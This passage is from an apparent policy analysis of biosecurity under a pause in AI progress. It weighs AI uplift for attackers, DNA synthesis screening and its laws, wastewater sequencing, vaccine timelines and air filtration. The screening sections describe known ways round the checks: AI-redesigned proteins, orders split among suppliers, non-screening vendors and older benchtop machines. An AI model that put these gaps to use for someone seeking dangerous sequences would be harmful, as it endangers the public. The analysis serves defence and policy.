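Automation could matter more, because AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment, and a machine that handles the liquids removes the need for manual skill. OpenAI reported in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 had made a standard laboratory method 79 times as efficient. That was a legitimate project with professional support, so it shows what a model can do for a capable laboratory but is weak evidence of what it can do for a beginner. Automated laboratories would keep spreading even if AI capability stopped advancing. For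 now they are expensive and belong to organizations that can check who their customers are, as suppliers of made-to-order DNA can.

### Does a small uplift matter?

People who accept all of this evidence can still disagree about the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people attempt a biological attack over some period, that each has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and that a success would kill a million people. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1%, and the expected number of deaths is 10,000. If models multiplied each person's chance of success by 1.4, the trial's estimate for a typical task, expected deaths would rise to 14,000. An effect too small for a trial to detect could therefore do more harm than most of the hacking described earlier.

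But the answer depends almost entirely on the starting probability, which is invented. If each attempt has a one in ten million chance of success, because nearly everyone fails on materials, judgment or release, the same uplift raises expected deaths from ten to 14. Someone who thinks tacit skill is the main barrier is in effect choosing the lower probability. The calculation also holds the number of attempts fixed, and AI could raise that too by leading more people to think they might succeed.

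Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how uplift in wet lab skill would relate to the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They thought that likelihood would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expect other barriers to offset much of the added skill, but a doubling of epidemic risk would still be an enormous increase.

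The tacit-skill argument has the better support for complete beginners using mid-2025 models. It is much weaker for trained people using the models of December 2026, who face fewer barriers and get better advice. A freeze would at least let researchers test the argument with trials whose results stayed relevant for years. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, so its results were partly out of date before anyone had analyzed them. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need a little over 600 participants to detect a doubling of the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate. The 2025 trial had a quarter as many and cost $1.9 million.

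## Can DNA synthesis screening close the route to dangerous sequences?

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence has to turn that sequence into physical DNA or RNA. Companies that sell custom DNA and RNA can refuse an order, so screening could stop an attacker before laboratory skill matters, whether the attacker's instructions came from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis "a key choke point" for this reason.

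DNA synthesis screening is older than useful AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus prompted private companies to look for ways to prevent misuse. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main group, set its first common standards in 2009, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a research program on AI-enabled biological threats. The US government published guidance a year later, and both the standards and the guidance were voluntary.

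### How a company checks an order

Screening software compares each order with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes. The protein comparison matters because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The software flags an order if its closest known relative is a sequence of concern.

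Vaccine developers and other researchers often need sequences from dangerous pathogens, so a flag doesn't prove bad intent. The company therefore also checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A specialist reviews the flagged order and decides whether to fill it, ask questions or refuse.

*Beyond sequence similarity* notes that screening software flags harmless genes from regulated organisms and can miss a hazardous sequence that looks unlike anything in its database.

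*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate that checking the customer costs £0.95 per gene-length order, which is under 1% of a £100 order but nearly 10% of a £10 one. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warned in 2024 that companies that screen would fall further behind their competitors on price as synthesis got cheaper. A freeze in AI capability would not stop that trend.

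### Upgrading the screening tools

AI has made one weakness of screening software more serious. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AI design tools can propose a different chain that should fold into much the same shape. Software that looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences may not recognize the DNA that encodes the new chain.

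*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, tested how serious the problem was. According to heise online's *Study*, the researchers used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening tools, and thousands got through. The toolmakers then worked with the researchers on upgrades and deployed them. Horvitz reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that upgraded software can flag dangerous proteins even after AI has altered their sequences.

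The researchers ran these tests entirely on computers, without making any of the redesigned proteins. They used the proteins' predicted shapes to estimate which ones would probably work. Many of the thousands of designs the software missed might therefore have done nothing in a laboratory.

Later laboratory work with harmless proteins was somewhat reassuring. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, summarize it as evidence that the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade upgraded screening software while keeping the protein functional.

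As with a software patch, a toolmaker could write the upgrade once and protect every company using the tool. In some ways the upgrade worked better than a patch, because it only had to reach the companies that sell DNA, while a software maker may have to wait for millions of users to install a fix. A published software fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, but Wittmann and colleagues kept the detailed data from their 2026 study private. Researchers have to request it from IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva.

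Screening differs from software patching in who benefits. A company that patches its server protects that server, even if other companies do nothing. When a DNA supplier upgrades its screening, dangerous sequences become harder to buy from that supplier, but no one becomes immune to them. The upgrade therefore achieves little if an attacker can buy the same sequence from another supplier.

### Recognizing a sequence from its pieces

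Customers can also order a long sequence as several short pieces and join them later. Researchers do this routinely, but each piece gives the software less to recognize. In the 2026 study, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether the upgraded tools could still identify redesigned proteins from pieces of their genes.

The test used 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them AI redesigns that would probably work, cut into about 700,000 overlapping pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides (the single letters of DNA). Another 170,000 pieces came from 1,036 harmless proteins. A tool counted as catching a sequence of concern if it flagged at least one piece of it.

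Two of the four tools did about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, although newer versions of both did better.

Wittmann and colleagues scored the tools with Matthews's correlation coefficient, which penalizes both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

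TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool labels correctly, and TN is the number of harmless ones it labels correctly. FP is the number of harmless sequences it flags as dangerous, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. On a test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that gets 90 of each right scores 0.8, and one that gets 75 of each right scores 0.5. For 50-nucleotide pieces, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8.

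That is a wide range for a company choosing a tool, and even the top-scoring tool could create a lot of review work. A tool that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless orders would create 1,000 needless reviews for every 10,000 of them. The harmless proteins in this test were also AI redesigns, so ordinary orders may be easier to clear.

Wittmann and colleagues tested only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. The results therefore show how much harder a sequence is to detect after it is cut into pieces, but not what share of all redesigned sequences would get through. Each tool also received all the pieces of a sequence in a single order. If a buyer divided the pieces among several companies, no company would see the whole set.

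### Screening by function

The tools flagged fewer pieces when the pieces resembled the natural protein less. Any method that looks for resemblance will have this problem, so researchers want software that predicts what a sequence does. For a long sequence, software can predict the protein's shape and compare it with the shapes of known hazards. Short pieces are much harder to judge because the same piece may occur in many harmless genes. Wittmann and colleagues don't know whether 50 nucleotides of a heavily redesigned gene are enough to reveal the gene's function. They expect that a reliable judgment would also require information about the customer and other orders.

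No function-based screening tool is ready for daily use. According to the 2026 study, current design tools seem largely unable to produce sequences different enough from natural ones to require such a tool. *ADAPT* points out that even the AI-written genomes of viruses that infect bacteria stayed close enough to natural ones for ordinary screening to detect. Wittmann and colleagues still call for urgent work on new screening methods, because better design tools could make the existing software ineffective.

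### Companies that do not screen

The evidence on coverage is much less encouraging. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBBIS survey of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide. Public information showed screening at only 69 of them. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS in interviews that the suppliers they used did little or no screening.

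The count of 69 probably understates how many companies screen, since some may do so without advertising it. It also gives small and large suppliers equal weight. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said in 2024 that IGSC members, who have all committed to screening, made up a majority of the world market. Market share is a good measure of how many ordinary orders are screened, but it doesn't show how secure the system is, because an attacker needs only one willing seller.

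A commitment to screen also doesn't guarantee a refusal. In a published test, researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. This result is especially worrying because it involved a well-known natural virus, so better recognition of AI-redesigned proteins would not fix the problem.

Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from working out which suppliers might let an order through, and to keep DNA cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

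As a rough calculation of what the first two targets would achieve, suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would stop a dangerous order. Then 72% of suppliers would stop it, and a buyer who picked one at random would succeed 28% of the time. If a refusal had no further consequences, a buyer who tried up to five suppliers would succeed 81% of the time. If the first refusal led to a report that stopped the buyer, the chance would stay at 28%, so reporting suspicious orders matters about as much as detecting them.

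Sharing information matters even more when a customer splits an order among suppliers, because each supplier may see nothing worth refusing. Zakaria and colleagues describe early work on methods for screening across orders, and proposals to give companies legal protection when they share information about suspicious orders. A screening service used by many suppliers could in principle compare orders without the suppliers showing each other their customers' designs, but it would miss orders placed with companies outside the service.

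### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that makes custom DNA in the user's own laboratory. The user doesn't have to order each sequence from a supplier, so checks on mailed orders don't apply. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine and build in software that checks what the user tries to make.

James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), described checks on the buyer of a DNA synthesis machine as one of several layers of control. A check at the time of sale is weak on its own, because the owner may resell the machine or other people may use it. Checking each synthesis job is stronger, but only if the machine can't run without permission.

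The new US policy adopts the stronger approach. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, a machine under the policy may run a job only if a government-verified screening service has authorized it, and may work offline only in limited circumstances.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy covers only new synthesizers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older machines but doesn't require them to, and a malicious owner would want to keep an unrestricted machine.

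### What the law requires in December 2026

No major jurisdiction yet enforces a screening duty on every company that sells synthetic DNA.

| Place | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded research | National policy of November 5, 2026 | Binding condition of funding, phased in by October 2027 |
| United States, all suppliers | Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Proposals |
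| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| China | No national screening guidance; some large suppliers follow IGSC rules | Voluntary industry commitment |

**United States.** The November policy replaces a 2024 framework that was also tied to research funding. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a verified screening service, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

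CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the main change is verification. Under the old system, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. NIST will also send test orders to see whether the checks work, which would expose a failure like the one in the influenza test. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

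The policy does not directly cover buyers who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A lone attacker would presumably have none either. The policy may still affect such buyers indirectly, because a supplier that has to screen orders from universities may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers does not have this reason to screen.

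Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy, 王 reports, but thought that someone could still get around it by splitting an order among suppliers. The 2024 framework was to require suppliers, starting in October 2026, to check for short sequences that customers could assemble into dangerous ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

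Congress could extend the duty to the whole market. The two bills have bipartisan support, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one that covers every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the signatories). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because they already pay for screening and compete with companies that don't.

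**European Union.** The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025, but it isn't law. According to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, the act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Companies would also have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would have to include screening. The proposal is broader than the American policy.

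The United Kingdom's guidance covers sequence checks, customer checks, benchtop machines and the handling of suspicious orders. It closely resembles the requirements of the binding regimes, but suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it.

Mehta and Hopkins call China the largest market without national screening guidance. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese suppliers, take part in the IGSC and say they screen orders. That helps, but the influenza test suggests that IGSC membership doesn't prove a supplier would refuse a dangerous order.

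American screening rules could affect suppliers abroad. Buyers in the United States account for roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep those customers. They think a US requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate fits a law covering the whole American market better than the present policy. Even under such a law, suppliers that don't sell to Americans could carry on as before, and an attacker might look for those suppliers.

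### What a freeze would add

A freeze would help most with the technical part of the problem. Researchers could test the screening software against every available design tool, fix whatever got through, and expect the fixes to last. At present, each new design tool may produce sequences that the last upgrade does not catch. If Wittmann and colleagues are right that today's tools can rarely make a working protein that escapes upgraded software, that software might remain adequate for as long as the design tools did not improve. Function-based screening would still be a useful addition, but developers would not have to rush to finish it before the next model appeared.

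If a halt on frontier chatbots did not cover biological design tools, those tools could keep improving and screening could become less effective. Attackers might also find better ways to use unchanged tools, so screening would need repeated testing even under a complete freeze.

The gaps in coverage have little to do with how capable AI is. A freeze would give NIST time to build its testing program, legislators time to pass the pending bills, and laboratories time to replace old synthesizers. But it would not make a supplier screen orders if no law requires it and competitors save money by skipping the checks. The number of orders would probably keep growing too. Zakaria and colleagues cite a forecast that the DNA synthesis market will grow from $5.95 billion in 2026 to $24.06 billion in 2034. If the share of unchecked orders stayed the same, their number would grow with the market.

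Even universal screening would leave other routes open. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without having it made from scratch, so some attackers would never need to place an order. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

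## How fast could outbreak detection and medical defenses catch up?

If screening fails and someone releases a contagious agent, the number of cases grows exponentially while defenders prepare. Suppose cases double every five days. In 100 days they double 20 times, which is about a millionfold increase, so ten cases become roughly ten million. Detecting the outbreak one week earlier would reduce the number of cases at the start of the response by a factor of about 2.6 (2^(7/5)).

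This calculation assumes that nobody changes their behavior and that the disease never runs short of people to infect. Real epidemics slow as people stay home, isolate the sick or become immune.

Slowing the spread can achieve more than responding sooner. Suppose each infected person infects two others after five days and then stops being infectious, so new cases double every five days. If a measure prevents a quarter of those infections, each person infects 1.5 others on average, and new cases grow about 3,300-fold in 100 days instead of about a million-fold. To get the same reduction from speed alone, defenders would have to respond about six weeks earlier. If the measure prevents half of the infections, the outbreak stops growing.

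### Why biology may favor attackers

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, RAND, 2025) concluded that attackers currently have the advantage. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarizes the five differences between attack and defense on which that conclusion is based.

| Difference | Argument | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A pathogen multiplies by itself after release, while people have to develop, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine | Attack |
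| Cost | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions | Attack |
| Number of threats | An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a variant, as well as the time and place | Attack |
| Tolerance for failure | An attacker can fail and try again, but a single failure of defense could be catastrophic | Attack |
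| Access to tools and knowledge | Governments, universities and companies have more money and can work openly | Defense, for now |

The difference in speed is the hardest of these points to dispute, but some of the others are weaker than they look. Spending on defense also reduces ordinary disease, so a hospital that buys better ventilation gets fewer cases of flu even if no attack comes. Attackers can't always try again, since a failed attempt may lead to an arrest. Defense can also partly fail without allowing a global catastrophe. An outbreak that health workers stop at 200 cases is still a tragedy, but a much smaller one.

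Dario Amodei similarly wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay quoted by the blog The Course Correct, that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". He also thought better technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, in which defenders eventually find and patch nearly every flaw, applies poorly to disease outbreaks. Vaccinating people is much slower than updating software, because health workers have to reach them one at a time and immunity takes days or weeks to develop. The human body also keeps most of the features that pathogens exploit, so defenders cannot steadily reduce the number of flaws as they can in software.

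A defense against one agent may not stop another, even a close relative. Ervebo is a licensed vaccine against Ebola virus. When the related Bundibugyo virus caused a large outbreak in 2026, researchers had to start a new trial to find out whether Ervebo would protect people from it, as CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) explains. (CEPI is an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.)

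### Finding an outbreak in sewage

Infected people shed genetic material from many viruses into sewage, often before they see a doctor. In 2013, Israel's monitoring program found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat, and the government vaccinated children before any of them became paralyzed. The response worked so well partly because a polio vaccine already existed.

The United States now monitors wastewater on a national scale. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system covered about 45% of the population from 1,871 sites in 2024. Half of the results reached the national database within seven days of sampling. Laboratories typically took two to three days to test a sample, and reporting the result took another four, so speeding up reporting would help at least as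 much as speeding up testing.

Most of these laboratories use PCR, a cheap and sensitive test that detects only genetic sequences chosen in advance, so they cannot find a virus that nobody thought to look for. Health departments can quickly add a test for a known threat. Between 2023 and 2024, as avian flu spread among dairy cattle, the number of sites testing for H5 influenza rose from 25 to 551.

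Metagenomic sequencing reads all kinds of genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle detect a new or engineered virus. But human viruses account for only about one in 10,000 of the sequences in wastewater. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers. SecureBio Detection, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, has estimated how much sequencing it takes to find a virus among them.

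Its method, described in SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*, starts by estimating r, the share of sequences that would come from a virus if 1% of people had it. If that share rises and falls in proportion to infections, and a fraction p of people have the virus, a laboratory that needs to see k of its sequences must read about

N = k / (100 × r × p)

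sequences in total. If a tenth as many people have the virus, the laboratory has to read ten times as many sequences.

*Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that detecting the virus that causes COVID-19 takes roughly $1,000 of sequencing per sample when one person in 1,000 is infected. A virus would cost more to detect if infected people shed less of it into sewage.

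Laboratory time also matters. SecureBio currently takes 14 days to get from a sample to a result that officials can act on, and has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut this to three days. The table below combines both factors for a city of a million people in which an outbreak starts with one infection and doubles every five days. It ignores the wait for the next sample.

| Sequencing per sample | Infections needed for detection | Infections at the alarm, 14-day processing | Infections at the alarm, 3-day processing |
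|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 (day 50) | about 7,000 (day 64) | about 1,500 (day 53) |
| $10,000 | 100 (day 33) | about 700 (day 47) | about 150 (day 36) |

Ten times as much sequencing raises the alarm 17 days earlier, and faster processing raises it 11 days earlier. With two samples a week, sequencing would cost about $104,000 a year at the lower level and just over $1 million at the higher one. A country could afford the higher level much more easily in a few large cities than at 1,800 sites.

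Sampling in better places can also reduce the cost. McLaren's team found that human viruses were typically 13 times as abundant, relative to everything else, in pooled waste from airplanes at Boston's airport as in the city's sewage. That would cut the $1,000 cost to about $75. Air travelers are also among the people most likely to bring in a new disease. But the analysis covered four days at one airport, and an airplane sample contains waste from far fewer people, so it may miss a rare infection.

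Wastewater sequencing sometimes does much better than these thresholds suggest. SecureBio (2026) reported that its network, CASPER, had detected a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people, but nobody knows how many cases the network missed. CASPER is also small. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* put its coverage at twenty cities in October 2025.

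### What limits surveillance

AI capability is not the main obstacle to faster detection. SecureBio already uses frontier models to examine suspicious sequences, which has cut its human reviewers' work by about 80%. It expects most of its planned speed gains to come from better sample transport, laboratory automation and reorganized data processing, which require little new research. Its laboratory could process more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because the materials are expensive.

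US government spending on genomic surveillance is falling. It was about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025, according to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026). It fell to $155 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the president requested only $70 million for 2027. The paper cites a Houston program that does metagenomic testing for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per sewershed (the area that drains to one sampling point), or $52 million for 1,000 sewersheds.

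At that price, broad national coverage would take most of the money in the reduced 2027 request. The figure comes from one program, though, and $500 does not buy very sensitive detection. Even if all $500 were spent on sequencing, McLaren's estimate implies that about one person in 500 would have to be infected before the laboratory could reliably detect the virus.

An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. Adalja and colleagues found that some American monitoring programs are not connected to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and that results from airport monitoring do not always reach the nearest city. They call this a problem of governance, not technology, so neither better AI models nor a freeze in AI capability would fix it.

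Britain is putting more effort into samples from patients. By July 2026, 18 National Health Service sites were setting up or running sequencing for people with severe respiratory illness, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). Sequencing produced a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Unlike sewage samples, hospital samples can show who is ill and be matched to how badly. But hospitals collect them only after somebody has become seriously ill, which for a disease with a long incubation period could be weeks after the virus began to spread. The government's wastewater system covered 31 sites and tested for 12 chosen pathogens, so it would probably miss a new one.

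### Vaccines and the 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having a vaccine ready for initial use and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. The Bundibugyo outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on May 17, 2026, has been a realistic test of this goal. The timeline below draws on *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (CEPI, 2026), and a later CEPI announcement.

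| Time since the declaration | Progress |
|---|---|
| 3 days | CEPI activates networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial experts that it had set up in advance |
| 2 weeks | CEPI funds three vaccine projects |
| 11 weeks | Two of the vaccines are in Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people |
| Day 100 (August 25) | No approved vaccine; CEPI still needs $128 million |
| Day 149 (October 13) | The main trial of effectiveness awaits ethical and regulatory approval |
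| Day 197 (November 30) | The first vaccine designed for the virus enters that trial |

By November 30, officials had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths in the country. The outbreak grew far more slowly than the one in the opening example. If it had started from a single case on the day of the declaration, reaching 12,100 cases in 197 days would mean an average doubling time of about two weeks. It started from more than one case, so the actual doubling time was longer. An airborne disease whose cases doubled every five days would have left much less time to respond.

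Designing the vaccines was among the quickest steps. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of a University of Oxford vaccine. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, say the other steps could be delayed by money, trial sites, regulation, manufacturing capacity and weak disease monitoring on the ground. CEPI wants more funding, so it has an interest in stressing these obstacles, but the dates support the general point. A perfect AI model that designed the vaccine on the first day would have saved the developers a few weeks at most out of more than six months.

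Some of the remaining time is hard to remove. To learn whether a vaccine works, researchers compare infections among people who received it with infections among people who did not, or who received it later. They have to find people at risk, persuade them to take part and wait for some to fall ill. In an emergency, regulators could accept weaker evidence, such as a strong immune response, but they would risk giving millions of people a vaccine that did not work or caused harm.

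Manufacturing would become a bigger obstacle in a pandemic. The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by the end of November. That may be plenty for vaccinating only the contacts of known cases, as in the trial, but it would cover less than 1% of the Congolese population.

AI could help more by letting developers finish vaccines before an outbreak. The UK government describes an AI-designed vaccine from the University of Cambridge meant to protect against whole families of viruses, starting with coronaviruses. If such vaccines work, defenders would no longer need a new one for each virus within a family, which would reduce the advantage attackers get from choosing the agent. These vaccines still need trials, but a capability freeze would allow years to run them, and researchers could keep designing candidates with existing tools.

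### Masks and cleaner air

Masks and air cleaning don't depend on recognizing the agent, because a filter removes particles whether they carry influenza or an unknown virus. This is the main argument against the view that biology hopelessly favors attackers. A country can install these defenses years in advance, and an attacker can't get around them just by choosing a different airborne virus.

The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, shows how this works. It gives the chance that someone in a shared room becomes infected as

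P = 1 − e^(−Iqbt/Q)

I is the number of infectious people in the room, q is the number of infectious doses each gives off per hour, b is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t is the number of hours spent there, and Q is the volume of clean air supplied per hour. Suppose one infectious person gives off ten doses an hour in a 200-cubic-meter office, and a colleague who breathes half a cubic meter an hour stays for eight hours. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, Q is 400 cubic meters per hour and the colleague's risk is about 9.5%. If ventilation and filters together supply six air changes an hour, the risk falls to about 3.3%.

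A well-fitting respirator lowers the risk further by reducing how much virus the colleague inhales. If it blocked 95% of the particles, the risk in the poorly ventilated office would be about 0.5%. Many people wear masks loosely or take them off to eat, so real protection is usually lower.

The equation assumes that air in the room mixes evenly, which understates the danger of sitting next to an infectious person. People also catch diseases at home, where few would install industrial filters. Engineers can measure how well a filter cleans the air, but it is far less certain how much an epidemic would slow if public buildings had cleaner air. Still, as the opening example showed, cleaner air could make a large difference without preventing most infections.

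Reusable respirators are an established technology, so the main limits are money and manufacturing. At $30 each, an invented but plausible price, equipping 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million. A government has to buy them before an outbreak, since every country will want them once it starts. Britain plans to replenish its stockpiles of protective equipment and improve its plans for distributing them.

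Ventilation and filters need installation, electricity and maintenance in millions of buildings, and the owner who pays for them gets only part of the benefit. Building codes could require them. Far-UVC lamps, which use a short wavelength of ultraviolet light to inactivate microbes in occupied rooms, raise more technical and regulatory questions, including long-term safety and the ozone they can produce. Researchers can answer those questions without more capable AI.

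Masks and clean air don't protect against every agent. Ebola viruses spread mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died, so cleaner office air would have done little against the Bundibugyo virus. Health workers in such an outbreak need gloves and gowns, and the dead need to be buried safely. Filters also wouldn't stop a disease that spreads through food, water or insects. But the agents most likely to spread around the world in weeks are respiratory, and masks and clean air work best against those.

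### Using the time well

Kevin Esvelt, who founded the Nucleic Acid Observatory project, combined these measures into a strategy called "delay, detect, defend". "Delay" means slowing the spread of the ability to cause a pandemic, for instance by screening DNA orders and discouraging research to identify new pandemic viruses. "Detect" means sequencing that doesn't depend on a list of known threats. "Defend" means protective equipment and cleaner air to keep essential workers safe, so that supplies of food, water and electricity continue even if a vaccine is months away.

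The order matters because the first part gives the others more time. A freeze would delay at least the dangers that depend on better AI. If a government spent five years of the freeze installing filters, stockpiling respirators and expanding sequencing, an attacker would then face a much harder target. If it cut its disease surveillance budget instead, as the United States has been doing, the delay would achieve little.

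The Course Correct's essay objects to treating "defense-dominance" as a single goal that inventors can reach by building defensive technology, because the balance depends on who is fighting whom and over what. A measure that protects a country from one enemy may embolden another.

The essay illustrates this with an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls against its neighbors. One neighbor has secretly stockpiled a contagious weapon but has never used it, fearing that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a defensive project makes a biological attack more likely. Vaccines could have the same effect if a government secretly immunized its own population before releasing an agent.

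The objection is strongest against one-sided defenses like these. Unlike the walls, air filters in the target country would make an attack there less effective. The essay also accepts that the defender is clear in some conflicts, such as an attack by a lone terrorist. It supports some defensive technology but argues for more effort on alliances, investigations and stopping threats early.

More masks, sequencing and clean air are fairly likely to help against a lone attacker who relies on a chatbot. Their effect on the threat from states is harder to predict. States can employ expert biologists with or without AI, and whether they attack depends partly on what they think their rivals are planning. A rival's stockpile of respirators could make its plans seem either more or less alarming.

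## Would defenders do better under a freeze or with better models?

The fair comparison for a freeze is continued progress, because a world without AI is no longer an option. Attacks could easily double in the two years after a freeze as existing models spread, but that would not show that the freeze had failed, since attacks might have quadrupled if models had kept improving.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and that the length of task models complete about half the time was doubling roughly every four months. The hospital in the earlier example needed three years to clear its backlog of patches. If the doubling continued for that long, the task length would grow from 12 hours to about 6,100, or three years of full-time work. By the time the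 hospital was prepared for the models of 2026, far stronger ones would exist.

Favaro and Clark also considered what would happen if models stayed at their mid-2026 level. They still expected major changes, but of the three futures they described, this one would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. They thought this outcome was unlikely because no capability they could measure had begun to level off.

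### What a fixed target is worth

A repair lasts whether or not models improve. The security technologist Bruce Schneier noted in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that attackers can never again use the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox. But once a stronger model arrives, defenders can no longer be confident that no other flaws remain. AISI's hardened test network kept out GPT-5.6 Sol, and then two newer models broke into it in every completed run. A freeze would prevent such surprises, except those that come from new ways of using old models.

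The earlier example of old and new flaws can roughly illustrate the difference. In a freeze, it settled at about 200 open flaws. Suppose instead that a new model arrives every six months and makes more old flaws findable.

| Situation | Old flaws open, on average | New flaws open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, after the cleanup | almost none | 200 | about 200 |
| Each new model reveals 1,000 old flaws; defenders fix half in six months | 1,440 | 200 | about 1,640 |
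| The same, but defenders fix 90% in six months and new code has a tenth as many flaws | 430 | 20 | about 450 |
| The same improvements, but each new model reveals only 100 old flaws | 43 | 20 | about 60 |

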